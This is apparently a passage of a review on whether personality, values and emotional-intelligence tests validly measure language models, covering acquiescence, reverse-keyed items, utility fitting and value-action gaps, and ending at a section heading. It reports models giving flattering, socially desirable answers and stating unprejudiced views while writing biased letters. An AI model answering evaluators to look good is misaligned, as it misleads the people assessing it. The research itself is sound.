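The main instrument was the IPIP-NEO, a public 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory was a second measure of the same traits, and eleven further tests covered related areas such as mood, aggression, creativity and values. Each item was given in a separate prompt, and the recorded answer was the option the model gave the highest probability.

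Eighteen models took the tests. Instruction-tuned models gave far more consistent answers than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Cronbach's alpha for PaLM 62B, a Google base model with 62 billion parameters, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the traits. For Flan-PaLM 62B, its instruction-tuned counterpart, all the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Validity followed a similar pattern:

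| Model | Correlation between the two tests of the same trait | Margin over correlations with other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The first column of figures shows convergent validity, and the second shows discriminant validity, for which the researchers required a margin of at least 0.40. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the strength of a trait's correlation, ignoring sign, with the traits it should be distinct from. This is 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is high for five traits that are only weakly related in people. The eleven other tests also gave mostly sensible results in the larger instruction-tuned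 models. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to set the traits through prompts. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and added qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" to make nine levels. When they targeted one trait at a time, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 in eleven of twelve models. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score rose by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score then ranged from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only target.

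The largest models also wrote social media posts under the same trait prompts, and a text-analysis program rated the personality expressed in them. These ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favours the models, because an instruction to be extremely extraverted raises both measures. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour in 11 models without personas, and found only one that was significant and in the expected direction.

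### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured acquiescence in models directly. They gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. After reversing the reverse-keyed items, they computed

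agree bias = average score on forward items − average score on reversed items

A respondent who answers consistently gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, and the chance of drawing a bias that large from the human distribution was below 0.5 percent. Sühr and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause, if the raters preferred answers that agreed with them.

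### How response style produces a high alpha

As the earlier four-item example showed, acquiescence can produce a respectable alpha on its own when every item runs in the same direction. To separate it from a trait, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer with a simple model:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

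Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias b is the respondent's tendency to choose higher or lower numbers regardless of the item's content. A strong trait therefore shifts the answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while a bias shifts them all in the same direction.

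Suppose a group of models with the same trait level takes a ten-item test. The bias has a variance of 0.6 between models and the noise has a variance of 0.4, so each item has a variance of 1.

If all ten items are forward-keyed, the total score contains the bias ten times. Its variance is 10² × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 64, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/64) = 0.94. If three items are reverse-keyed instead, scoring them backwards turns +b into −b, so the total contains the bias only 7 − 3 = 4 times. The variance falls to 4² × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 13.6, and alpha falls to 0.29.

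| Reversed items out of ten | Variance of the total | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 42.4 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4.0 | −1.67 |

The models behave identically in every row, so an alpha of 0.94 here reflects only the choice of items.

Real models come close to this pattern. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models the five scales of the IPIP-NEO and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them questionnaires and others choice tasks such as lotteries. Items correlated less with one another on scales with a larger share of reversed items (r = −0.95). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced scales. In people, the relation was much weaker (r = −0.41), and balanced scales were still internally consistent.

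Simple acquiescence cannot explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. Between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each IPIP-NEO trait are reversed, so a tendency to agree with every statement would have lowered alpha. The length of the questionnaire does raise alpha, and with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of 0.25 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.95. But even that correlation requires answers that follow the content of the statements. The model may have made the simulated respondents differ in how extraverted or careful they were, or only in how admirable they were. The second possibility would explain why supposedly separate traits correlated at around 0.4 to 0.6.

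### Looking for the five factors

If a questionnaire works in models as it does in people, its items should also group in the same way. In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues had the three models answer the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, under 100 personas like those Serapio-García and colleagues used. None of the models produced the five groups of items found in human data, and only GPT-4 separated forward from reversed items, to a limited extent.

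They also measured how well the answers fitted the expected structure, using the comparative fit index, on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. With a single factor per trait, the fit was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, so by this measure the test is not ideal for people either. They then added the three narrower facets that the test's designers built into each trait, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion. This raised the fit to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4 when it answered all the items in one conversation.

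GPT-4's alpha in that condition was 0.92, higher than the 0.87 for humans. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha cannot be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fails. Their claim is slightly too strong if Sijtsma and colleagues are right that alpha does not require items to measure the same thing. GPT-4's answers may well be consistent, but there is no good evidence that extraversion makes them consistent.

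*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The people and models answered the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures traits such as sadistic cruelty and entitlement. The second test was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out a factor analysis. For the other two models, the analysis of the HEXACO items either did not converge or returned correlations above 1. When the researchers grouped the items without assuming a structure in advance, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reversed items. The human data roughly matched the expected structure, although the fit was also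 mediocre.

GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, but these averages alone could mislead a researcher into reporting the model as dangerous. Its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with honesty-humility, at about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. It is implausible that a respondent would become more sadistic as it becomes more honest, so the positive correlations more likely reflect a response style that varies from run to run.

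However, these results don't rule out personality in GPT-4. Peereboom and colleagues varied only the temperature and the random draw, and they acknowledge that runs of one model may therefore have had no trait differences for factor analysis to find. Sühr and colleagues' result is stronger because their respondents had different personas, so their traits could differ.

### Wording, option order and flattering answers

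Language models' personality scores can change with the format of the answer options, which should not affect a person's score. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave the 300-item questionnaire to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, using three prompts published by other researchers. The first prompt lists lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", the second lists numbered options, and the third asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The scores differed significantly between prompts for every trait in a large majority of comparisons. The prompts aren't fully equivalent, since the second announces descriptions of other people and asks how similar each one is to the model. Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping the prompt the same and reversing the order of the options or the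 direction of the scale. Scores changed again, most visibly for ChatGPT under the third prompt, whereas earlier studies of people found that this reversal made no difference.

Gupta and colleagues also reject the persona method. They compare it to asking one person to take a test many times while impersonating different people, and declaring the test valid. Shu and colleagues share their doubts about reliability in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, another 2023 paper, which Peereboom and colleagues cite.

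Social desirability bias is harder to detect than acquiescence, because a respondent trying to look kind agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am cold", just as a kind one does. In a PNAS Nexus study by Salecha and colleagues, models taking personality tests shifted their scores towards traits that people generally admire, such as extraversion (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*). Peereboom and colleagues' averages mostly fit this pattern. All three GPT models scored above people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and generally scored lower on the dark traits, apart from GPT-3.5's two high scores.

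Balanced keying does not protect against socially desirable responding. This bias pushes forward and reversed items in opposite directions, just as the trait does, so it counts as part of the trait in the model that Meyer and colleagues use. A test can therefore pass every check for acquiescence and still measure how well a language model can identify which answers look good.

### A validity study from 2026

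In March 2026, Yibai Li and four co-authors published *AI Psychometrics*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper by Pellert and colleagues. They tested convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and report that the models met nearly all the criteria, with the newer model in each family doing better. The survey's 13 statements concern whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again, rather than personality.

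To obtain 500 varied sets of answers from each model, the researchers picked a question at random, filled in a random answer from 1 to 7, and let the model answer the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in view. If the model continues with numbers close to the random first answer, its scores on every scale will be low when that answer is 2 and high when it is 6. This shared variation raises alpha, and because all 13 statements are positive, there are no reversed items that would reveal the pattern. GPT-4o's alphas were 0.91 to 0.96, all higher than those of the 248 people surveyed for comparison, but one would expect such values from this design whether or not the model understood the constructs. Sühr and colleagues also fixed the first answer in this way, on a questionnaire that does have reversed items, and the five factors did not appear.

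"Predictive validity" in this study means that answers about usefulness and ease of use predicted answers about buying in the same survey. They explained 44 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's answers about buying and 60 percent in people's. For external validity, the researchers required both links to be positive and significant, as they were in people. However, ease of use had a much stronger link than usefulness with people's intention to buy (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness had the stronger link in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o, for example).

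### Do the problems persist in newer models?

Most of the critical studies used models from 2023 and early 2024. Meyer and colleagues' 56 models included ten proprietary ones tested in April and May 2026, among them three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, a Gemini model and Grok 4.2. All 56 answered without personas.

Their test of response bias correlates respondents' average answers to forward items with their average answers to reversed items, before reverse-scoring. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on one set score low on the other, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the Big Five traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in 20,993 people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models. Bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation between respondents, which is 9 to 16 percent for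 people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

Individual scores can be split into trait and bias in the same way. A model that averages 3.6 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reversed ones has an estimated trait of 3 + (3.6 − 3.4)/2 = 3.1 and a bias of (3.6 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.5. The 56 models clustered near the midpoint on every trait but varied widely in bias, in both directions. Some therefore tended to disagree with items whatever their content, the opposite of what Sühr and colleagues found. Training models to please people cannot easily explain this tendency to disagree.

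The proprietary models did better than the open models, but their forward–reverse correlations, though weaker, were still positive. Their bias was about as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also computed each model's profile from the forward items alone and from the reversed items alone. Their index of the difference between the two profiles averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open models, and was 0.09 for the average person. The human figure makes people look more consistent than they are, because when thousands of respondents are averaged, those who lean high cancel out those who lean low.

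The 81 to 90 percent is a share of the differences between models, so even a small bias would produce a high figure if developers had trained all their assistants to have similar characters. The finding therefore damages rankings, such as a claim that one model is more extraverted than another, more than it damages claims about what assistants have in common. However, a shared helpful character ought to appear as high agreeableness, and the models as a group stayed near the midpoint.

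Meyer and colleagues tested sensitivity to the prompt by changing the option order, the way they extracted answers and whether the model could see earlier items. The link between reversed items and consistency held in all ten conditions. They did not repeat the factor analyses, so the evidence of missing factors still comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that critics tested models that were too small or too old. Results improve with model size in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. Sühr and colleagues concede that PaLM may be better at simulating a range of people than the models they tried, or that a 300-item test may work better than a 60-item one. Size helps less for models without personas. Among the 46 open models in Meyer and colleagues' study, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and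 the relation was not significant for any trait.

Better prompts are another option. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) replaces one-line biographies with structured interviews designed to bring out personality. It reports that simulated respondents then vary in a more human-like way and that their scores predict personality-related behaviour. This is a good answer to the complaint that personas are thin, but the scores still describe assigned characters. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García also defends his method as a way to check whether a given test predicts real behaviour, and argues that rules for AI are pointless "if you don’t know what you’re measuring".

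A third group of researchers has changed the questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduces TRAIT, a multiple-choice test with 225 times as many questions as the original tests it draws on. Its developers used GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations to expand 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They did this partly because of refusals, since the eight models examined refused nearly half the items on ordinary self-assessment tests. In *LMLPA* (2025), Zheng, Wang and colleagues also built a personality test specifically for language models, and they report that it measures distinct traits.

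Multiple-choice scenarios avoid questions that don't suit an assistant, such as whether it likes parties, and they have no "agree" option for a model to favour, but a model may still favour an option for its label or position. In Meyer and colleagues' lottery tasks, where the respondent picks between two gambles, models showed this bias much as they favoured one end of a rating scale, and the bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire. A scenario test therefore needs the high-trait answer to appear equally often in each position, just as a questionnaire needs reversed items. For existing questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier version of this remedy, flipping the rating scale on half the items without changing the statements, but they have not yet tested it.

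## Surveys and forced choices about values

Values questionnaires are as open to acquiescence and flattering answers as personality questionnaires. Researchers have therefore added tests that ask the model to give up one good thing for another. The results depend heavily on whether the model may decline to choose.

### Rating scales, dilemmas and fitted utilities

Most rating scales follow Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types by the motive behind them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged the types in a circle, where neighbours such as universalism and benevolence are easy to pursue together and opposites such as self-direction and conformity tend to conflict.

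One of his questionnaires lists single values with a short definition, such as "Social Power: control over others, dominance", and respondents rate each one. The other, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, asks for similarity to described people, such as someone who wants to be rich, as GPT-3's values questionnaire did. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a version with 57 portraits, a scale from 1 to 6 and 19 narrower values. Its scores are relative to the respondent's own average. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual way of doing this, called centring:

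value score = average rating on that value's items − average rating on all items

Centring subtracts a respondent's overall average from their score on each value, so someone who averages 5 on benevolence, 3 on power and 4 overall scores +1 and −1. A second respondent who answers one point lower throughout gets the same scores, so centring removes a general tendency to choose high or low numbers. It also prevents anyone from scoring high on every value. Miotto and colleagues reported above-average scores for GPT-3 on all ten values, which would have been impossible with centring. Centring does not correct for flattering answers, because they raise some values more than others.

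General surveys can serve the same purpose. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave World Values Survey questions to 106 models and counted each question for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values.

Geert Hofstede's survey of cultural dimensions, designed to compare countries, has 24 questions. Standard equations turn the average answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also measured these dimensions indirectly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the tested model to rate its preference between the letters. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1.

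Moral dilemmas with two options set values against each other. AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset by Chiu and colleagues, expands short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, into detailed scenarios. If a model chooses to lie, that might count as a win for protection over truthfulness. After thousands of dilemmas, each value gets an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Each win raises a value's rating, and a win over a highly rated value raises it more.

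The most ambitious method fits a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told them to reply only with "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), which gives

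P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If no set of numbers fits well, the choices don't follow a single ranking.

### Evidence that the answers have structure

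Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate was below 1 percent in the largest models, and the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs.

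Some models chose "A" in both orders when a comparison was close. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way to express indifference, and averaging the two orders improved the fit. However, a fixed bias towards "A" that outweighs small differences in preference would produce the same answers. An indifferent model without a position bias should give each label half the probability, according to the criterion in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026).

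Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, also found structure in models' answers, without starting from a list of values. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, then compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Their inconsistency score is 0 when the answer probabilities never change and reaches about 0.46 when a model switches completely between supporting and opposing a position. Across related questions on controversial American topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19, its base model 0.12 and 84 human participants 0.29. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

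The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues used the models' answer probabilities but counted each person's answer as 0 or 1. If a model's probability of supporting euthanasia falls from 60 to 40 percent, its preferred answer has changed, but its inconsistency score is under 0.1. A person who makes the same change gets the maximum score. If base models' probabilities were closer to even, this could help explain why they looked so consistent. The consistency also did not follow Schwartz's categories. Adding the name of an unrelated value to a questionnaire prompt shifted the answers more than adding the relevant one did.

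*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applies a harder test of coherence to newer models. It took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Models chose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. A sequence of seven versions therefore passes only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

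| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than Mini in both conditions, so coherence did not consistently increase with model size. Letting the models reason first helped more than size did. The criterion is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence, but a sequence also passes if the model rejects all seven versions every time.

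These failures are compatible with the low rate of cycles. The list of outcomes includes both a pet parrot and an asteroid impact, so three drawn at random usually differ greatly in desirability, and even a rough ranking will avoid cycles. Neighbouring versions of one outcome differ much less. The models may be reliable at judging large differences in desirability but poor at judging small ones.

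### Evidence that the answers depend on the format

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, and ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

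They then tested ten models without forcing them to choose an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion and 63 argued both sides. The effects of stronger prompts varied widely between models. One prompt warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an option. Mistral 7B v0.1 always complied with the forcing prompts, the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the prompts included threats, and GPT-4 almost never complied.

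Rewording the question also changed the results. Across ten near-identical phrasings, Mistral's position on the compass shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the models wrote opinion pieces instead of picking an option, Mistral switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 19. Neither switched in the other direction on any proposition. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall change as a move towards right-leaning libertarian positions, but a simpler explanation for the one-way pattern may be that the models tend to agree when given a rating scale, or to disagree when writing an essay, whatever the politics of the statement.

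*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models and cites evidence that their political lean is similar on other tests. The paraphrase results partly support this, since both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout. The test may therefore be good enough to detect a broad lean but too unstable to rank models with similar scores.

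Khan and colleagues found similar effects in larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or requiring the model to answer with a number instead of the option's full text, often changed the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a cover letter task, requiring the model to give its reasons before answering moved its average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale 2 points wide.

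Assigning a nationality did not solve the problem. With a prompt published for this purpose, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. After automatic prompt optimisation, they were still 1.9 times as far. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the answers models gave for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every cultural dimension, whereas the human scores were spread out.

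Khan and colleagues also tested the most quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had obtained this figure by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a. Because the gap in b is in the exponent, a small gap can produce a large ratio. A rate of ten to one means only that the gap equals the utility gained from saving ten times as many people, and that gain may be small if the number of people has little effect on the model's choices.

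Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others.

### Why both sets of results can be right

*Utility Engineering* varied the language, wording and labels in its robustness checks, but always required the model to choose one of two options. Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available, as did Röttger and colleagues in their unforced condition. Choices can be orderly in one format and still change in another. Someone who barely cares which of two films to watch might pick the same one every time if forced to choose, but say "either" if allowed to.

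This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Moore and colleagues also varied paraphrases and compared multiple-choice with open-ended answers. Model size probably accounts for part of it, since Moore and colleagues' conclusions concern models with at least 34 billion parameters, while Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Moore and colleagues also averaged the size of the changes, whereas Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of ten phrasings produced a contradictory answer. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of 62 propositions, or 23 percent. With this way of counting, a 2.5 percent chance of reversal on each phrasing, if independent, would be enough to make about 22 percent of propositions unstable. The instability was actually concentrated in certain propositions, so some answers were firm and others close to arbitrary,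 much as Llama 3 was firm on women's rights but not on euthanasia.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Consistency across questions would matter more if the answers also predicted choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 56 of Schwartz's values with 12 countries and 11 topics to make 7,392 cases. A model first rated its agreement with a value in one of these contexts, such as social power at work in India. In a separate prompt, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In this example, the action expressing social power was to make decisions for the team and enforce its deadlines.

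Shen and colleagues report substantial misalignment, based mainly on F1 scores, which they computed with "disagree" as the category of interest:

F1 = 2 × (cases where both answers reject the value) / (2 × those cases + all mismatches)

This formula leaves out cases in which the model both endorsed the value and acted on it, although they make up most of the data. The share of mismatches gives a different impression.

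| Model | Average F1 | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 15.5% |

The models' two answers therefore agreed in 81 to 86 percent of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since unrelated answers would still match 62.5 percent of the time if a model endorsed three quarters of the values in both tasks. For most of these models, stated values and chosen actions are linked, but imperfectly. GPT-3.5 is the exception, since in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches it rejected the value and then picked the action that expressed it.

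Faulty items may account for some of the gap. Annotators from the relevant countries checked 90 of the machine-written actions and judged that 12 percent did not accurately reflect the intended value or its rejection, which is close to the mismatch rate. The test is also still a questionnaire, since the models only choose described actions.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models' test scores with their behaviour on tasks that people ask them to do. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. One item from the sexism test is "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." To measure behaviour, they counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. They also checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black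 users, and had GPT-4o rate which moral concerns the models' advice on everyday dilemmas supported.

The scores held up under small changes in wording but not when the answer options were reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test when the order was reversed. The tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people, at 0.47 for sexism and racism. But none predicted behaviour well, as their correlations with the matching tasks were either weakly positive or negative. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to produce more biased letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

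A tendency to give acceptable answers across the tests would explain why the tests agree with one another but not with behaviour. A sexist statement in a questionnaire is much easier to recognise than a stereotype in a flattering letter. The exact correlations deserve less weight because the behavioural comparison covered only 16 models, which means a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and because the reliability of the behavioural measures is unclear. Still, a company that relied on the questionnaire to choose an unbiased model could easily choose one of the more biased ones.

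### When a model may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how the option to decline affects the match between models' stated values and their choices. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as privacy against truthfulness, and to resolve the AIRiskDilemmas scenarios. They then correlated the value rankings from the two tasks.

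When both tasks forced a choice, the correlation between the stated value rankings and those from the dilemmas varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the stated task only, it rose to about 0.7 for that model and increased for most others. Between 48 and 100 percent of stated answers were then neutral, so the stated ranking came only from comparisons in which the model took a side, and these appear to be the ones that predict its later choices. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisions remained to rank the values reliably.

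The probability that a model chooses x has two parts:

P(chooses x) = P(makes a choice) × P(chooses x, given that it makes a choice)

A forced-choice test makes the model take a side every time, so it measures only which side the model favours. Two models might both favour privacy in 80 percent of forced comparisons, although one takes a side 95 percent of the time when free to decline and the other only 5 percent. They would have the same value score but behave very differently with a user who asks for advice. When GPT-4o compared lives on the five-point scale, it never took a side, so its forced ranking describes only which lives it favours when it has to choose. Such a ranking is useful if a program makes the model sort applicants without allowing ties, but it is poor evidence of how the model would answer an ordinary question.

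The neutral answer may not be the model's real position either. Mazeika and colleagues expected that GPT-4o might deny favouring any nationality if asked directly, and developers have good reason to train it to do so. Its behaviour in a task that doesn't mention values would help show whether the denial is accurate. The closest test in *Utility Engineering* uses open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to open-ended answers, though the questions are still about preferences.

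Even tests that yield a ranking can produce very different orders. *STONIC* (2026) compares four ways of eliciting Schwartz's ten values from models, and conformity ranked ninth by one method and first by another. When the method stayed the same, security ranked first on the MoralChoice dilemmas and benevolence ranked first on a set built from everyday user questions. A claim that security is a model's top value is therefore incomplete without the elicitation method and the set of dilemmas.

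## Emotional intelligence tests

Unlike values dilemmas, some tests of emotional intelligence have right answers. These tests measure what psychologists call ability emotional intelligence, as distinct from trait emotional intelligence, which people report about themselves in questionnaires. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider self-report unsuitable for language models, so *EmoBench* uses only ability tests. This avoids acquiescence and flattering self-descriptions, but the validity of the scores then depends on the answer key.

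### Who decides the right answer

Most ability tests of this kind are situational judgment tests, in which the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses the best response or the most likely emotion. The University of Geneva press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do* (2025) gives an example in which a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the credit. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it silently or steal an idea back. The answer scored as correct is to talk to his superior. This seems sensible, but it could make things worse in some workplaces, so the correct answer depends on someone's judgment.

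Experts decide which answers are correct in some emotional intelligence tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) describes one such test, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM). A high STEM score means agreement with a small group of professionals, whose advice is also common in the books and articles that models learn from.

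Other tests base their answer keys on theory. The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) uses appraisal theory, which explains an emotion by how the person evaluates an event, for example whether it helps them and who caused it. One scenario states only that a person achieves a desired goal through their own actions, which is how the theory describes pride, so a model could answer correctly by remembering the definition.

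A third method scores answers by majority opinion, either counting the most popular answer as correct or measuring how close a respondent comes to the average. Paech (2023) criticises the crowd averages used in an earlier test, SECEU, and set the answers for EQ-Bench without a crowd. Majority scoring is especially awkward for language models because they learn to predict what people write, so a high score may only show that their answers are typical.

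Consensus scoring can also give typical answers a score far above the human average. Suppose that on each item, 45 percent of people choose the keyed answer and the rest split evenly among four others. The average person scores 45 percent, but a respondent who always gives the most popular answer scores 100 percent. Expert and theoretical keys have the same problem wherever they match the popular choice. Outscoring the average person is therefore weaker evidence of insight than it may seem, because popular answers can be enough to do it.

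### EmoBench and its human baseline

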